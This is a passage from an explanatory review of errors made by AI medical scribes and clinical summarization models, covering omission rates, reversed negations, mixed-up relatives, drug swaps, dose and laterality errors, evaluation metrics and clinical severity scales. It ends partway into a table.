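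The share of notes with at least one omission doesn't have this problem. Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to check 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and 18% contained an accidental omission. Fox and colleagues reported 15.4%. The two studies' methods have little in common, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the scribes in the 2026 study were not unusually thorough.

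Rates per sentence look much lower. In a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for a vendor, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. In a note of 20 sentences, if errors fall independently, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{20} \approx 0.26$$

or about one note in four. A vendor can thus describe the same product as 98.5% accurate or as wrong in a quarter of its notes.

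None of this shows whether scribes do worse than doctors, because Fox and colleagues had no clinicians' notes for comparison. They cite two studies that compared scribes with clinicians. Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standard cases to eleven scribes and eighteen people, and thirty raters scored the scribes' notes lower on every aspect of quality. Palm and colleagues (2025), who have ties to the vendor whose product they tested, reported hallucinations in 31% of its notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. The 20% may include real errors, but also things the doctor knew that nobody said aloud.

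### Errors that patients noticed

*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) has some evidence from England of what happens when a faulty note enters a real record, which simulated consultations can't show. Healthwatch, the official body that represents patients there, published the findings in July, after patients had complained to its local branches about errors in their records. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 accounts from people who chose to write in.

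Several of these people had found errors that staff had missed. One summary gave a wrong diagnosis, which the patient noticed because she was a health professional. The clinic eventually corrected it and told her it was a typo. A patient with a communication disability found that the notes in the NHS app didn't match what they had meant to say. Another patient found the letter to their GP more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

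At the end of August, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarized further details from a Guardian report. The wrong diagnosis was apparently demyelination, a type of nerve damage, although the test result had been negative. One scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, when the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned it.

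These are the same kinds of error that Fox and colleagues found in simulated consultations, which is some reassurance that their results apply to real care. The cases can't show how common the errors are, since people with a complaint are more likely to write in, and patients can report only the errors they notice. England's health service uses 27 scribes, and nobody has published a count of errors across them. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes an official Canadian audit of scribes that the provincial government had recommended. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information, but the test used only two simulated conversations.

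In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation does not count as a medical device as long as a clinician reviews the note. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on how carefully clinicians read the notes. Fox and colleagues did not test how many of their 618 findings a doctor would have caught before signing. In Healthwatch's poll, 69% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with scribes if their clinician clearly committed to checking what the software had written.

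## Why is negation fragile?

Much of a clinical note is about what the patient doesn't have. Doctors ask about fever, chest pain or blood in the stool partly to rule out dangerous diseases, so a recorded "no" can matter as much as a symptom. A summary that drops or adds this one word reverses the finding, and the sentence still reads well.

### What a "no" covers

In linguistics, the scope of a negation is the part of the text it applies to. The table shows the scope of negation in common clinical phrasings. The chest X-ray sentences appear in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Scalar Scores*, the liver scans in *PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026), and the patient's answer in *Dr. Summarize* (Joshi, Katariya and colleagues, 2020). The examples for "denies" and "negative for" are constructed.

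| Form | Example | What the negation covers |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis of liver." | Signs of cirrhosis on this scan. Early cirrhosis may show none. |
| "No" before an adjective | "There is no large pleural effusion or pneumothorax." | Large effusions. The patient may have a small one. |
| A list under one "no" | "There is no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax." | All three findings. |
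| "Without" | "lipiodol puddles in S7 without identifiable viable tumor" | Living tumour. The lipiodol, an oily substance left from treatment, is there. |
| "Denies" | Denies fever but has a cough. | The fever. "But" ends the scope. |
| "Negative for" | Throat swab negative for streptococcus. | One bacterium. The patient may still have another infection. |
| An answer | Asked whether their back hurts, the patient writes "nope my back feels fine". | The pain, which only the question mentions. |

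Shortening a list can drop a negation. If a summary keeps only the pneumothorax from the list in the table, it must also keep the "no", even though two other findings separate "no" from "pneumothorax" in the source.

Fixed rules work poorly with this variety. NegBio, an older rule-based program, counted liver cancer as present in a report with the line "No obvious hypervascular nodule nor HCC in both lobes liver". (HCC is the most common liver cancer.) Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the program's need for complete sentences, which radiologists often don't write. Their small language model, trained on 32 labelled reports, classified this report correctly.

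Some abbreviations are ambiguous even to people. One of the liver reports contains "R/O metastasis" ("rule out metastasis"). Lin and colleagues treat this as a negation, and their radiologists labelled the metastasis absent. But doctors also write "R/O" when they suspect a disease and still want to exclude it, so a summary could wrongly describe the metastasis as either absent or suspected.

In conversation, the scope of a negation often depends on what the previous speaker said. One patient told an online doctor that they had taken isotretinoin for acne, had stopped five months earlier, and had taken "nothing for the bradycardia" (a slow heartbeat). The basic network that Joshi and colleagues tested wrote "off of bradycardia for last 5 months" in its summary. The patient's "nothing" referred to treatment, but a reader might conclude that the slow heartbeat had gone away.

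### One word decides

Most wrong words leave part of a statement intact. If "mild swelling" becomes "marked swelling", the reader still knows there is swelling. But dropping the "no" from a denial produces a complete and plausible statement of the opposite. The change can be even smaller in Chinese, where "can" and "cannot" may differ by a single character. In the pneumoconiosis example from 2023, this difference determined whether the sentence meant that a test could or could not detect the disease early.

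The position of the negating word may also matter. In "No evidence of pneumothorax", a model generates "No" before it names the finding. That choice depends on the findings but also on how often impressions in the training data begin with "No". After "No", the rest of the stock sentence becomes very probable. This would explain why radiology summaries sometimes deny a finding that is present.

In a conversation, the easiest words to copy are often affirmative. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, a doctor asked a patient, "did you take any medication for it?" The patient answered "no", and the basic network wrote "took medication for it." Nearly all of this summary comes from the question, and only the patient's one-word answer made it false. The same network also made the opposite mistake, writing "no chest pain while coughing" for a patient who had answered "yes and breathing" when asked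 about such pain.

### What training rewards

The usual training method gives a "no" no special weight. For a source $x$ and a reference summary of $n$ tokens, training tries to reduce the average loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose the reference has 30 tokens, one of them a "no", and a model gives this word a probability of 0.5 when it could have given it 0.95. The average loss rises by

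$$\frac{\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.5}{30} \approx 0.021$$

The loss would rise by as much if the model were equally unsure whether to write "seen" or "identified", although that choice makes no difference to the patient.

Equal weighting explains only why training puts no extra emphasis on "no", even though omitting it does unusual damage. It doesn't mean that models should get "no" wrong more often than other words. The word is very common in clinical text, so models see it often in training, and the loss is much larger if a model gives the correct word a probability near zero. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the equal weighting by adding a term to the loss that raised the model's scores for medical terms, the two tokens before each term, and negation words.

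### What overlap scores miss

Researchers have usually chosen between summarization models with overlap scores such as ROUGE. Take "no evidence of pneumothorax" as the reference and "evidence of pneumothorax" as the summary. All three words of the summary are in the reference, so precision is 1. The summary contains three of the reference's four words, so recall is 0.75. The score based on single words is then

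$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.75} \approx 0.86$$

Two correct summaries score lower:

| Summary | Meaning | F1, single words | F1, pairs of neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidence of pneumothorax | Reversed | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| no pneumothorax | Correct | 0.67 | 0 |
| pneumothorax is absent | Correct | 0.29 | 0 |

In longer texts, a missing "no" barely lowers the score. If a summary otherwise matches a 50-word reference, its single-word F1 is 0.99.

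These scores usually aren't part of the training loss, but they can affect which model people use. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used ROUGE to choose their training settings for radiology reports and consultations. A version that reversed a few findings could have been chosen if its wording was otherwise closer to the references.

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Kendall's tau to measure how well such scores agree with the number of errors experts found in machine-written radiology reports. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the single-word score, tau was 0.23 on a set of 100 reports and 0.01 on a set of 624. Counting the findings in the two reports, without checking whether any were right, gave 0.29 and 0.26. The experts counted errors of every kind, so these figures show a general weakness of overlap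 scores, of which negation is probably an extreme case.

Matching phrases by meaning doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since a symptom and its denial are about the same thing. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes diagnostic software that matches phrases from a patient's history to a standard list of symptoms. In 26 cases, the software matched a denial to a positive term and then counted the term as evidence for a disease. Denied hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis, and denied pain became "pain insensitivity", a rare disorder. So even if a summary records a denial correctly, the next program that processes it can reverse the meaning.

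### Early attempts to model negation

In 2020, Joshi and colleagues tried to build negation handling into the summarizer. They split chats from a telemedicine service into short exchanges, each beginning with a doctor's question. Doctors wrote the reference summaries and put a special marker in front of every negated statement. The team trained on 1,365 of the 1,690 usable exchanges.

Their starting point was a pointer-generator network, which chooses at each step between copying and generating a word. They added a third option, writing the negation marker:

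$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + c\,A(w) + m\,N(w)$$

Here $V(w)$ is the probability of generating the word $w$ from the vocabulary, $A(w)$ is the total attention the network gives to that word in the source, and $N(w)$ applies only to the negation marker. The weights $g$, $c$ and $m$ add to 1. The network could thus learn separately when to negate and which words to write. The team also tried a penalty for giving too little attention to "no", "nope", "not" and "doesn't" in the source.

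To measure the effect, they used a rule-based program to find the negated medical terms in each summary and calculated an F1 score. The basic network scored 70.1 out of 100. Adding the marker raised this to 76.9, and then adding the attention penalty raised it to 81.5. The marker also fixed the network's errors in summarizing the medication and chest-pain exchanges.

The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the test set had only 167 exchanges. One of the team's networks, which had no negation component, scored 67.3 on the test set but 76.9 on the 158 exchanges set aside for tuning. That 9.6-point difference between two small samples is almost as large as the improvement.

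Doctors hardly noticed a benefit either. Two of them compared summaries from the basic network with those from a fuller version that had the marker, the attention penalty and some other additions. They preferred the fuller version for 26.9% of the exchanges and the basic one for 25.7%, and considered both good for 42.5%. When the only change was to encourage the network to copy more, they preferred the changed version for 37.1% and the basic one for 18.5%. Joshi and colleagues noticed that the sentences became less coherent as the handling of negation improved, which may be why the doctors saw so little benefit in the fuller version.

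Pretrained transformers soon replaced this design, the pointer-generator network that did so badly on consultations in Zhang and colleagues' test. The transformer in that test, a small multilingual model called mT5, did much better without any special handling of negation, but it still made negation errors. In one consultation, it dropped the "not" from a key sentence, while a version also trained to reject inverted sentences kept the word. Zhang and colleagues plausibly credit the additional training, but one example can't establish that it was the cause.

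### Do current products still reverse negations?

The best recent count comes from the notes that Fox and colleagues collected from three commercial scribes in 2026. In one search, they looked for denials recorded as symptoms and symptoms recorded as denials, and found 167 candidates. The strict panel of models upheld 24 of these (14.4%), slightly above the 10.5% it upheld across all candidates.

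The 24 reversals were still only 3.9% of all 618 findings. The same panel upheld 97 candidates from the search for invented content, 78 from the search for omissions and 37 from the search for wrong doses and measurements. In the 2023 study of small models, 14 of 188 errors (7.4%) were negation errors. The studies' methods differ too much to tell whether negation errors have become rarer, but they don't appear to be among the most common types in either study.

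The share of negations that a model gets wrong would be a better measure of fragility. None of these studies counts the negations in its texts, so any estimate is rough. If each of the 565 notes contained ten denials, the 24 upheld reversals would be about 0.4% of them. Even if all 167 candidates were real reversals, the share would be about 3%.

The errors were also concentrated in a few consultations. Sixteen findings were false denials of swelling or redness, all from two of the scribes and only four consultations. In one case, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found them swollen and red, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Another group of 20 findings included negative histories nobody had asked about.

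The early network that wrote "took medication for it" dropped a denial the patient had given, whereas the scribes added denials that patients hadn't given. Fox and colleagues did not test the cause, but a likely one is that notes about a painful joint often include a phrase such as "denies swelling or redness", which the model then reproduces by default. If so, many current negation errors are template errors, like the stock denials in radiology, and improving how models process the word "no" may not prevent them.

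They found that no two scribes made a negation error in the same consultation, at least according to their keyword-based grouping. This is weak evidence against the idea that a few difficult sentences cause errors in every product, but with so few errors, the lack of overlap could be due to chance.

### Recognizing a negation

A model that checks negations well may still get them wrong when it writes a summary. It can check a single statement by comparing it directly with the source, but when writing a note it has to get every denial right while also selecting, ordering and shortening the material.

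Huang and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates whether a report supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it. They wrote 131 test items covering negation, uncertainty and clinical details such as left versus right. Jev answered 125 correctly. After looking at the errors, the team corrected three of their own labels and simplified one statement, which raised Jev's score to 129. On this revised set, Jev got all 22 direct negations right.

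One of the two remaining errors was a double negation: "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion." The report stated that the patient had a left effusion, but Jev judged that the report contradicted this sentence. Read literally, the sentence denies only that there is evidence against an effusion, which is weaker than claiming that one exists, but both readings are consistent with the report. Radiologists seldom write like this, so the failure probably matters little in practice.

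The other error was about scope and is more realistic. The statement concerned a broken femur (thigh bone), and the chest X-ray report included the line "No acute osseous abnormality". Jev judged that the report contradicted the fracture. But a chest X-ray doesn't show the thigh, so the "no" covers only the bones in the image. A summary that turned this line into "no fractures" would make the same mistake.

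A larger test used 1,398 sentences from chest X-ray reports, each altered to turn a present finding into an absent one. With the complete original report for comparison, Jev detected 91.9% of these changes. Of the seven other kinds of factual error, it did better only on added medical devices, at 94.5%. It detected 84.9% of changes in severity and 66.9% of changes in the name of a device. Reversed findings thus seem easier to recognize than most other errors, although Jev still missed about one in twelve.

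Special handling of negation no longer seemed to help much. One version of the software used Jev to check separately whether the statement and the report were negated, then used the results to correct its judgment. Removing this correction hardly changed the software's agreement with the experts' error counts.

Older and smaller models had more trouble with negation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini answered 56.3% of questions about narrative clinical guidelines correctly, but only 31.6% of those where the right answer was "No". One source stated that adding dry needling to physical therapy for neck pain "provides no added benefit", but the model answered that it did provide a benefit. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that models checking clinical notes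 for errors sometimes reversed phrases like "no evidence of".

Sun and colleagues asked models to find errors in whole radiology reports without telling them where to look. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.74 on negation errors, 0.81 on left-right confusions and 0.54 on speech recognition errors, so negation again wasn't the hardest type. The task was harder than Jev's, which involved one sentence at a time, so we can't tell from the scores how much models improved between the two studies.

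Some of the test reports in that study also lacked the error they were supposed to contain. GPT-4 had planted most of the errors, and two reviewers checked a sample of 48 reports that were meant to have a negation error. Only 30 did. In most of the others, GPT-4 had omitted the finding from the impression instead of contradicting it. By comparison, 63 of 66 left-right errors were planted correctly. If the rest of the data had the same problem, some answers counted as missed negation errors were actually correct.

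*Beyond Scalar Scores* found a similar problem when a model was asked for a clinically insignificant negation error. The model changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with", which negates nothing. The request may have been nearly impossible, since reversing a finding almost always matters clinically. Still, benchmarks that count such edits as errors make a detector look worse than it is.

Models that read X-ray images can also wrongly deny a finding. In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), some models chose an option such as "No pneumothorax" for an image that showed one. Averaged across five open models, the rate of this error was highest for pneumothorax. This is weaker evidence about negation in language, because an image model may fail to detect the finding in the first place.

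### Rare errors with large consequences

Evidence from 2026 suggests that negation errors are uncommon in notes and that capable models recognize most of them when they can compare a statement with its source. Negation is fragile mainly because a single error is so serious. Dropping a "no" makes a statement false, with nothing else in the sentence to show the error, whereas dropping an adjective usually only makes a statement vaguer.

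A false denial of a symptom is harder to catch than a false report of one. If a note wrongly reports blood in the stool, the next doctor will probably ask about it or order a test. The patient may go through an unnecessary examination, but the error has a good chance of being found. A false denial gives nobody a reason to look again. Wrongly writing "denies swelling or redness" is dangerous because a red, swollen joint can be infected, and an infection can cause permanent damage within days.

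Instructions for automated checkers should cover negation errors in both directions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the scribe study, includes a prompt for reviewing notes that illustrates a reversal with a note asserting a symptom the patient denied. The false denials about swelling are errors in the opposite direction. A strong model will probably generalize from the one example, but including an example of each would be safer.

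A low rate can still produce many errors when software writes every note. The 24 upheld reversals affected at most 4.2% of the notes that Fox and colleagues examined. At that rate, a clinic producing 100 notes a day would get up to four with a reversed statement. A false denial in a list looks like the true ones next to it, so the clinician has to compare the whole list with what the patient said to find it.

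## Why do medical entities end up in the wrong relation?

A summary can get every "no" right and still be false, because it gives one person's disease to another or one drug's dose to a different drug. Take this constructed source:

> Her mother had cancer in the left breast at 61. The patient has a 4 mm cyst in the right breast.

A faulty summary might read:

> Her mother had a 4 mm cyst in the right breast at 61. The patient has cancer in the left breast.

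The summary has exactly the same 21 words and numbers as the source, but it gives the patient her mother's cancer.

### The parts of a clinical fact

One way to identify such an error is to write each fact as a tuple, a list with a fixed slot for each kind of detail. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses four slots: entity, attribute, value and time. In the paper's example, the heart drug metoprolol means little in a record without the attribute "dosage" and the value "50 mg daily". The time might be "on discharge".

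Clinical facts also need a side, a person and a status. The status tells whether something is present, past, denied, suspected, planned or dependent on a condition. This gives

$$f = (\text{finding}, \text{side}, \text{value}, \text{time}, \text{person}, \text{status})$$

| | Finding | Side | Value | Time | Person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Breast cancer | Left | – | At 61 | Mother | Past |
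| Source | Breast cyst | Right | 4 mm | Now | Patient | Present |
| Summary | Breast cyst | Right | 4 mm | At 61 | Mother | Past |
| Summary | Breast cancer | Left | – | Now | Patient | Present |

In a relation error, the summary fills a slot with something from a different fact in the source. In an entity error, it often fills the slot with something that isn't in the source, such as a height of 1717 cm. The two types overlap, since naming the wrong person counts as an entity error even when the source mentions that person elsewhere. Negation errors and plans recorded as done are errors in the status slot.

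### A test for an antibiotic

In the erythromycin example from Zhang and colleagues, the patient could "get checked for erythromycin". As tuples, the doctor's advice and the summary look like this:

| | Finding or action | Side | Value | Time | Person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Test for mycoplasma antibodies | – | – | First | Patient | Advised |
| Source | Treatment with erythromycin | – | – | After the result | Patient | Only if positive |
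| Summary | Test for erythromycin | – | – | – | Patient | Possible |

The summary combines the test from the first fact with the drug from the second. It also drops the antibodies and the condition, so the patient isn't told what the test is for or when to take the drug. Some patients might think they need an allergy test.

The error is in the first column, which has to hold both an action and its object. The attribute slot that Zeba and colleagues use would separate the two, giving erythromycin the attribute "treatment" in the source and "test" in the summary.

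A likely cause is that the model merged two instructions into one. Merging saves space but removes words that showed what belonged together. Suppose a patient's mother has diabetes and her grandmother had breast cancer. A note might shorten this to "Family history: diabetes, breast cancer (mother)", and a reader can't tell whether "(mother)" applies to both diseases. In a consultation, the parts of one fact can also be several turns apart. For example, the patient names a drug, the doctor asks about something else, and the dose comes up a minute later.

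### Several candidates of the same type

A model can hardly link a drug to the wrong dose when the source mentions only one of each, but with three drugs and three doses it has to keep track of which dose belongs to which drug. Researchers call this binding and study it with artificial sentences.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) uses sentences like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". It describes earlier findings that a model gathers information about all the entities in a clause at the position of the last one, here "jam" or "pie".

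*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests a more specific hypothesis, that a model gives each pair an internal tag, or binding ID, so that Pete and jam share one tag and Ann and pie share another. To answer a question about Ann, the model would retrieve the food with her tag. The researchers take the model's internal vector at the question, subtract the average vector for one tag and add the average for the other. If the hypothesis is right, a question about Ann should then get the answer "jam".

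*Legible Failures* (2026) makes the task harder by listing eight pairs and then 64 random tokens before the question. A model that retained all eight possible answers but not how they were paired would be right one time in eight. A clinical summary with the same fault would contain the right drugs and doses in the wrong combinations.

These lists lack the extra clues that meaning provides in a real consultation. For example, 50 mg is a plausible dose of metoprolol but far too low a dose of paracetamol for an adult. The same clues can mislead a model when the source contains an unusual combination.

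### The grandmother's cancer

Relatives are easy to mix up because a family history often lists several relatives but only a few diseases. In one of the simulated US visits used by Fox and colleagues, the patient's maternal grandmother had had breast cancer, but Scribe C recorded it as the mother's. A mother is a closer relative, so a doctor who relied on the note would overestimate the patient's risk and might recommend screening earlier than necessary.

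The error contradicted the note's history section, so the scribe probably identified the relative correctly at first and made the mistake when it used the information again. The word "maternal" refers to the mother, which might make the two relatives easier to confuse. Breast cancer may also be mentioned more often with "mother" than with "maternal grandmother" in training data, and this learned association may have outweighed the transcript. Fox and colleagues did not test either explanation.

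All 18 reported findings of mixed-up relatives or family lines come from a single note, the only one Scribe C wrote for this consultation. Many are probably duplicates, so the count can't be used to estimate how often scribes confuse relatives.

A note can also give the patient a symptom that nobody has. In another consultation, a general explanation of meningitis mentioned a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, and the note recorded that rash as the patient's. The patient's documented rash did fade. A rash that doesn't fade can be a sign of a life-threatening infection, so the next doctor might send the patient to hospital. The panel unanimously rejected this candidate, so it isn't among the 618 findings, but the independent clinician judged it an error.

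### Drugs with similar names

Scribe C's notes also contain two drug swaps. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed Cetraben, a moisturizing cream, but the note lists cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. In another, the patient took ibuprofen for period pain, but the medication list has nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Both are entity errors because nobody mentioned the wrong drug in the consultation.

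Cetraben and cetirizine begin with the same three letters, and a doctor might recommend either for itchy skin, but cetirizine is the more widely known name. Scribe C worked from recorded speech, so the speech recognition may have transcribed the word incorrectly, or the model writing the note may have replaced an unfamiliar name with a familiar one. Familiarity can also contribute to a transcription error, because speech recognition favours words that are common or fit the context.

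Familiarity explains the second swap less well. Ibuprofen is a very common drug and a usual choice for period pain, so a model biased toward familiar drugs should have written it. A mishearing seems more likely, though the names don't sound especially alike. Fox and colleagues give no cause for either swap.

The second swap adds a false fact and removes a true one. A doctor reading the list may assume the patient has high blood pressure, and won't know that the patient takes a drug that can cause stomach bleeding or strain the kidneys. It is unclear how common such swaps are. Fox and colleagues did not search separately for wrong drug names, because judging them properly requires a standard drug dictionary, which their method lacked.

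### Doses and test results

In the paracetamol case, the note halved the dose although both of its numbers came from the consultation. It left out that each dose could be two tablets, so the daily maximum changed as follows:

$$2 \times 500 \times 4 = 4{,}000 \text{ mg} \quad\longrightarrow\quad 1 \times 500 \times 4 = 2{,}000 \text{ mg}$$

The 500 mg was the strength of one tablet, but the note gave it as the dose. A patient who followed the note might get too little pain relief. The reverse mistake would be worse. If a note gave the 1,000 mg dose as the strength of one tablet and still listed two tablets per dose, the daily maximum would be 8,000 mg, enough to cause serious liver damage.

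A note can misstate both the value of a test result and how certain it is. One patient remembered an HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, of about 7.7%. Scribe B recorded it as a definite 7.0%. Because 7.0% is a common treatment target for adults with diabetes, a doctor might see no reason to change the treatment. The note also made the patient's rough memory look like a laboratory result. Fox and colleagues found 21 errors in diabetes results, from all three scribes but only four consultations.

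### The wrong side

Small models have had a lot of trouble identifying the correct side of the body, even though the only options are usually left and right. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained the models on 1,900 German reports on thrombectomy, a stroke treatment in which doctors remove a clot from a brain artery through a catheter, and had them summarize another 100. A radiology resident compared the summaries from the four best models with the original findings and asked a senior neuroradiologist about discrepancies.

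Each of the four models hallucinated in 23–25% of its summaries. In 51 of the hallucinations (44.74%), the summary gave the wrong side for the reopened artery, and in another 35 (30.70%) it gave the wrong artery or segment. Another six summaries had both errors, which brings the wrong side to 57 of 114 hallucinations, or half. These shares are approximate because the study's totals don't quite agree with each other.

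Depending on the model, 54–64% of summaries named a side, and 70–79% of those named the correct one, or about 75% overall. This is a poor result because there are only two possible sides, so guessing would be right half the time. A model that found the correct side in half the reports and guessed in the rest would also reach 75%.

A thrombectomy report might mention both the right groin, where the catheter went in, and the left middle cerebral artery, which held the clot. Eminovic and colleagues suspect that models combine sides and vessels wrongly because the reports repeat them constantly and use many segment names, such as M1, A1 and P2, but they did not test this.

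Their explanation fits relation errors better than it fits invented vessels. One model described the A1 segment and the pericallosal artery, though the findings mentioned neither. Both belong to the artery that supplies the front of the brain, so once a model has written one name, it is more likely to write the other. This model seems to have relied on that learned association.

The models also differed in how readily they supplied missing details. The reports didn't always state how many times doctors had passed the catheter through to remove the clot. Gemma 2 gave a number in 56 summaries and was right in 23, while Mistral 7B gave one in only 38 but was right in 29. Omitting the number would have been safer than many of Gemma 2's guesses.

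All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ran in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy. The 2026 scribes seem to confuse left and right less often, since the panel upheld only four such findings in 565 notes. But many consultations don't involve a left or right side, so the comparison can't show how much models have improved.

### Which errors are easiest to confirm?

The strict panel in the scribe study upheld some types of candidate error much more often than others:

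| Type of error | Candidates | Upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Left and right confused | 35 | 4 | 11.4% |
| All types | 5,898 | 618 | 10.5% |

These figures are shares of the proposed errors, not error rates for the scribes. Fox and colleagues explain the differences by how easily a reviewer can check each type of error against the transcript. The reviewer can look up a dose or an attribution there. A missing fact is harder to settle because the reviewer has to decide whether it belonged in the note, and a strict reviewer can usually argue that it didn't.

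The panel upheld left-right confusion at about the average rate, although by this reasoning it should be among the easiest errors to confirm. With only 35 candidates, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 26%, so this may be chance. Some transcripts may also not specify the side, for example when a patient points and says "here".

The differences may also arise because the model that proposed the errors had already discarded those it classified as unimportant. Fox and colleagues don't report how many errors of each type it discarded. When they repeated the review with a lenient instruction, the types stayed in roughly the same order, but the shares were much closer together, from 63% to 94%, excluding left-right errors because the sample had only five. A strict audit therefore makes wrong doses look more common, relative to other errors, than a lenient one would.

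### Why matching the entities is not enough

Many automatic checks test whether each medical term in the summary appears in the source. They catch cetirizine and nifedipine, which never came up in the consultations, but they can't catch the error about the grandmother's cancer, because the mother, the grandmother and the cancer are all in the transcript.

The tuples show what such a check leaves out. Let $f$ be a fact in the summary, $f_i$ the content of its slot $i$, and $G$ the set of facts in the source. Leaving aside empty slots, a check that matches entities requires only that

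$$\text{for every slot } i \text{ there is some } g \in G \text{ with } f_i = g_i$$

A different source fact may supply each slot. A faithful summary has to meet a stricter condition:

$$\text{there is one } g \in G \text{ with } f_i = g_i \text{ for every slot } i$$

The false statement that the patient has cancer in the left breast meets the first condition. The source mentions a patient, a cancer and a left breast, but no single fact in it combines all three.

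Overlap scores have the same weakness. If the source in the breast example is used as the reference, the false summary gets an F1 of 1 for single words. For pairs of neighbouring words, 18 of 20 match, so the F1 is still 0.90. The other two pairs, "had cancer" and "has a", have become "had a" and "has cancer".

Zhang and colleagues used a check of this kind to select training data. They accepted a human-written summary as faithful if all its medical terms also appeared in the source. This may have done little harm, because people rarely mix up facts when they summarize. If used on a model's output, the same check would miss the errors in both the false breast-cancer summary and "get checked for erythromycin".

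The team tried to teach their models about relations by creating false summaries with the entities swapped. They used these summaries only for patients' questions. They left them out for radiology reports to save computing time, and also for the Chinese consultations, where the erythromycin error occurred.

Comparing whole tuples is better, but only if the tuples have the necessary slots. The software by Zeba and colleagues compares values that belong to the same entity and attribute, so it could detect a changed metoprolol dose. But it has no slot for the person who has the condition, so "Her mother had breast cancer" and "her grandmother had breast cancer" could both become a diagnosis of breast cancer and would then match.

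Software also has to extract the tuples from the text before it can compare them, and it can make the same kind of error it is meant to find. When two clinicians checked a sample of the extracted tuples, 91.5% matched the correct version exactly. Common mistakes included pairing a value with the wrong attribute. If the software makes this mistake when extracting tuples from the patient's record, it may flag a correct summary as false.

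## How do clinicians judge the severity of an error?

In a count of errors, a wrong date carries the same weight as a wrong dose. To judge which is more severe, someone with medical training has to estimate what might happen to the patient if nobody corrected the text. Researchers rarely ask for such estimates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

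### Scales of harm

The simplest scales have two grades. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor if not. Adams and colleagues call a mistake critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment. In ReXVal, a set of machine-written chest X-ray reports, radiologists also counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately.

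*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 0 to 7, adapted from a US government scale for reporting harm to patients. A 0 means no potential for harm, 1 distress or inconvenience, 2 additional treatment, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm and 7 the potential for death. Fox and colleagues used three grades for the errors they found in notes from commercial scribes.

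| Study | Grades | Dividing line | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Major, minor | A major error could change diagnosis or management. | Two doctors per note, and a senior clinician where they disagreed |
| Adams and colleagues | Critical, minor | A critical error could harm treatment, now or later. | Six hospital clinicians |
| Williams and colleagues | 0 to 7 | Each grade names the harm that could follow. | One emergency physician |
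| Fox and colleagues | Critical, supporting, peripheral | A critical error would plausibly change care or safety. A supporting one only makes the record worse. | A language model, with two clinicians regrading samples |

All of these grades are predictions, since nobody followed patients to see what the errors did. The two-grade scales also don't measure how bad the harm might be. An error that leads to an unnecessary blood test and one that leads to a fatal overdose would both be major, because both change the patient's management.

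Asgari and colleagues therefore graded the major errors again, using a method from the safety rules for medical devices. It combines an error's worst likely consequence with how often the error occurs to give a risk score from 1 to 5. This method also has a grade called "major", but there it includes the death of one patient. The grid of scores appears in the 2024 preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*. A trivial error that occurs in more than 90% of notes scores 3, the same as an error that could kill several patients but occurs in fewer than 1%.

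The team tested each version of its software on only 25 notes, which is too few to show that an error is that rare. If an error never occurs in $n$ notes, its true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 25 notes this is about 11%.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

Everyone on Asgari's team worked for Tortus AI, whose note-writing product they were developing. In 18 experiments, they varied the prompt or the steps that a 2023 version of GPT-4 followed to turn a consultation into a note. Fifty doctors checked every sentence of the notes against the transcript, and vice versa.

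| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
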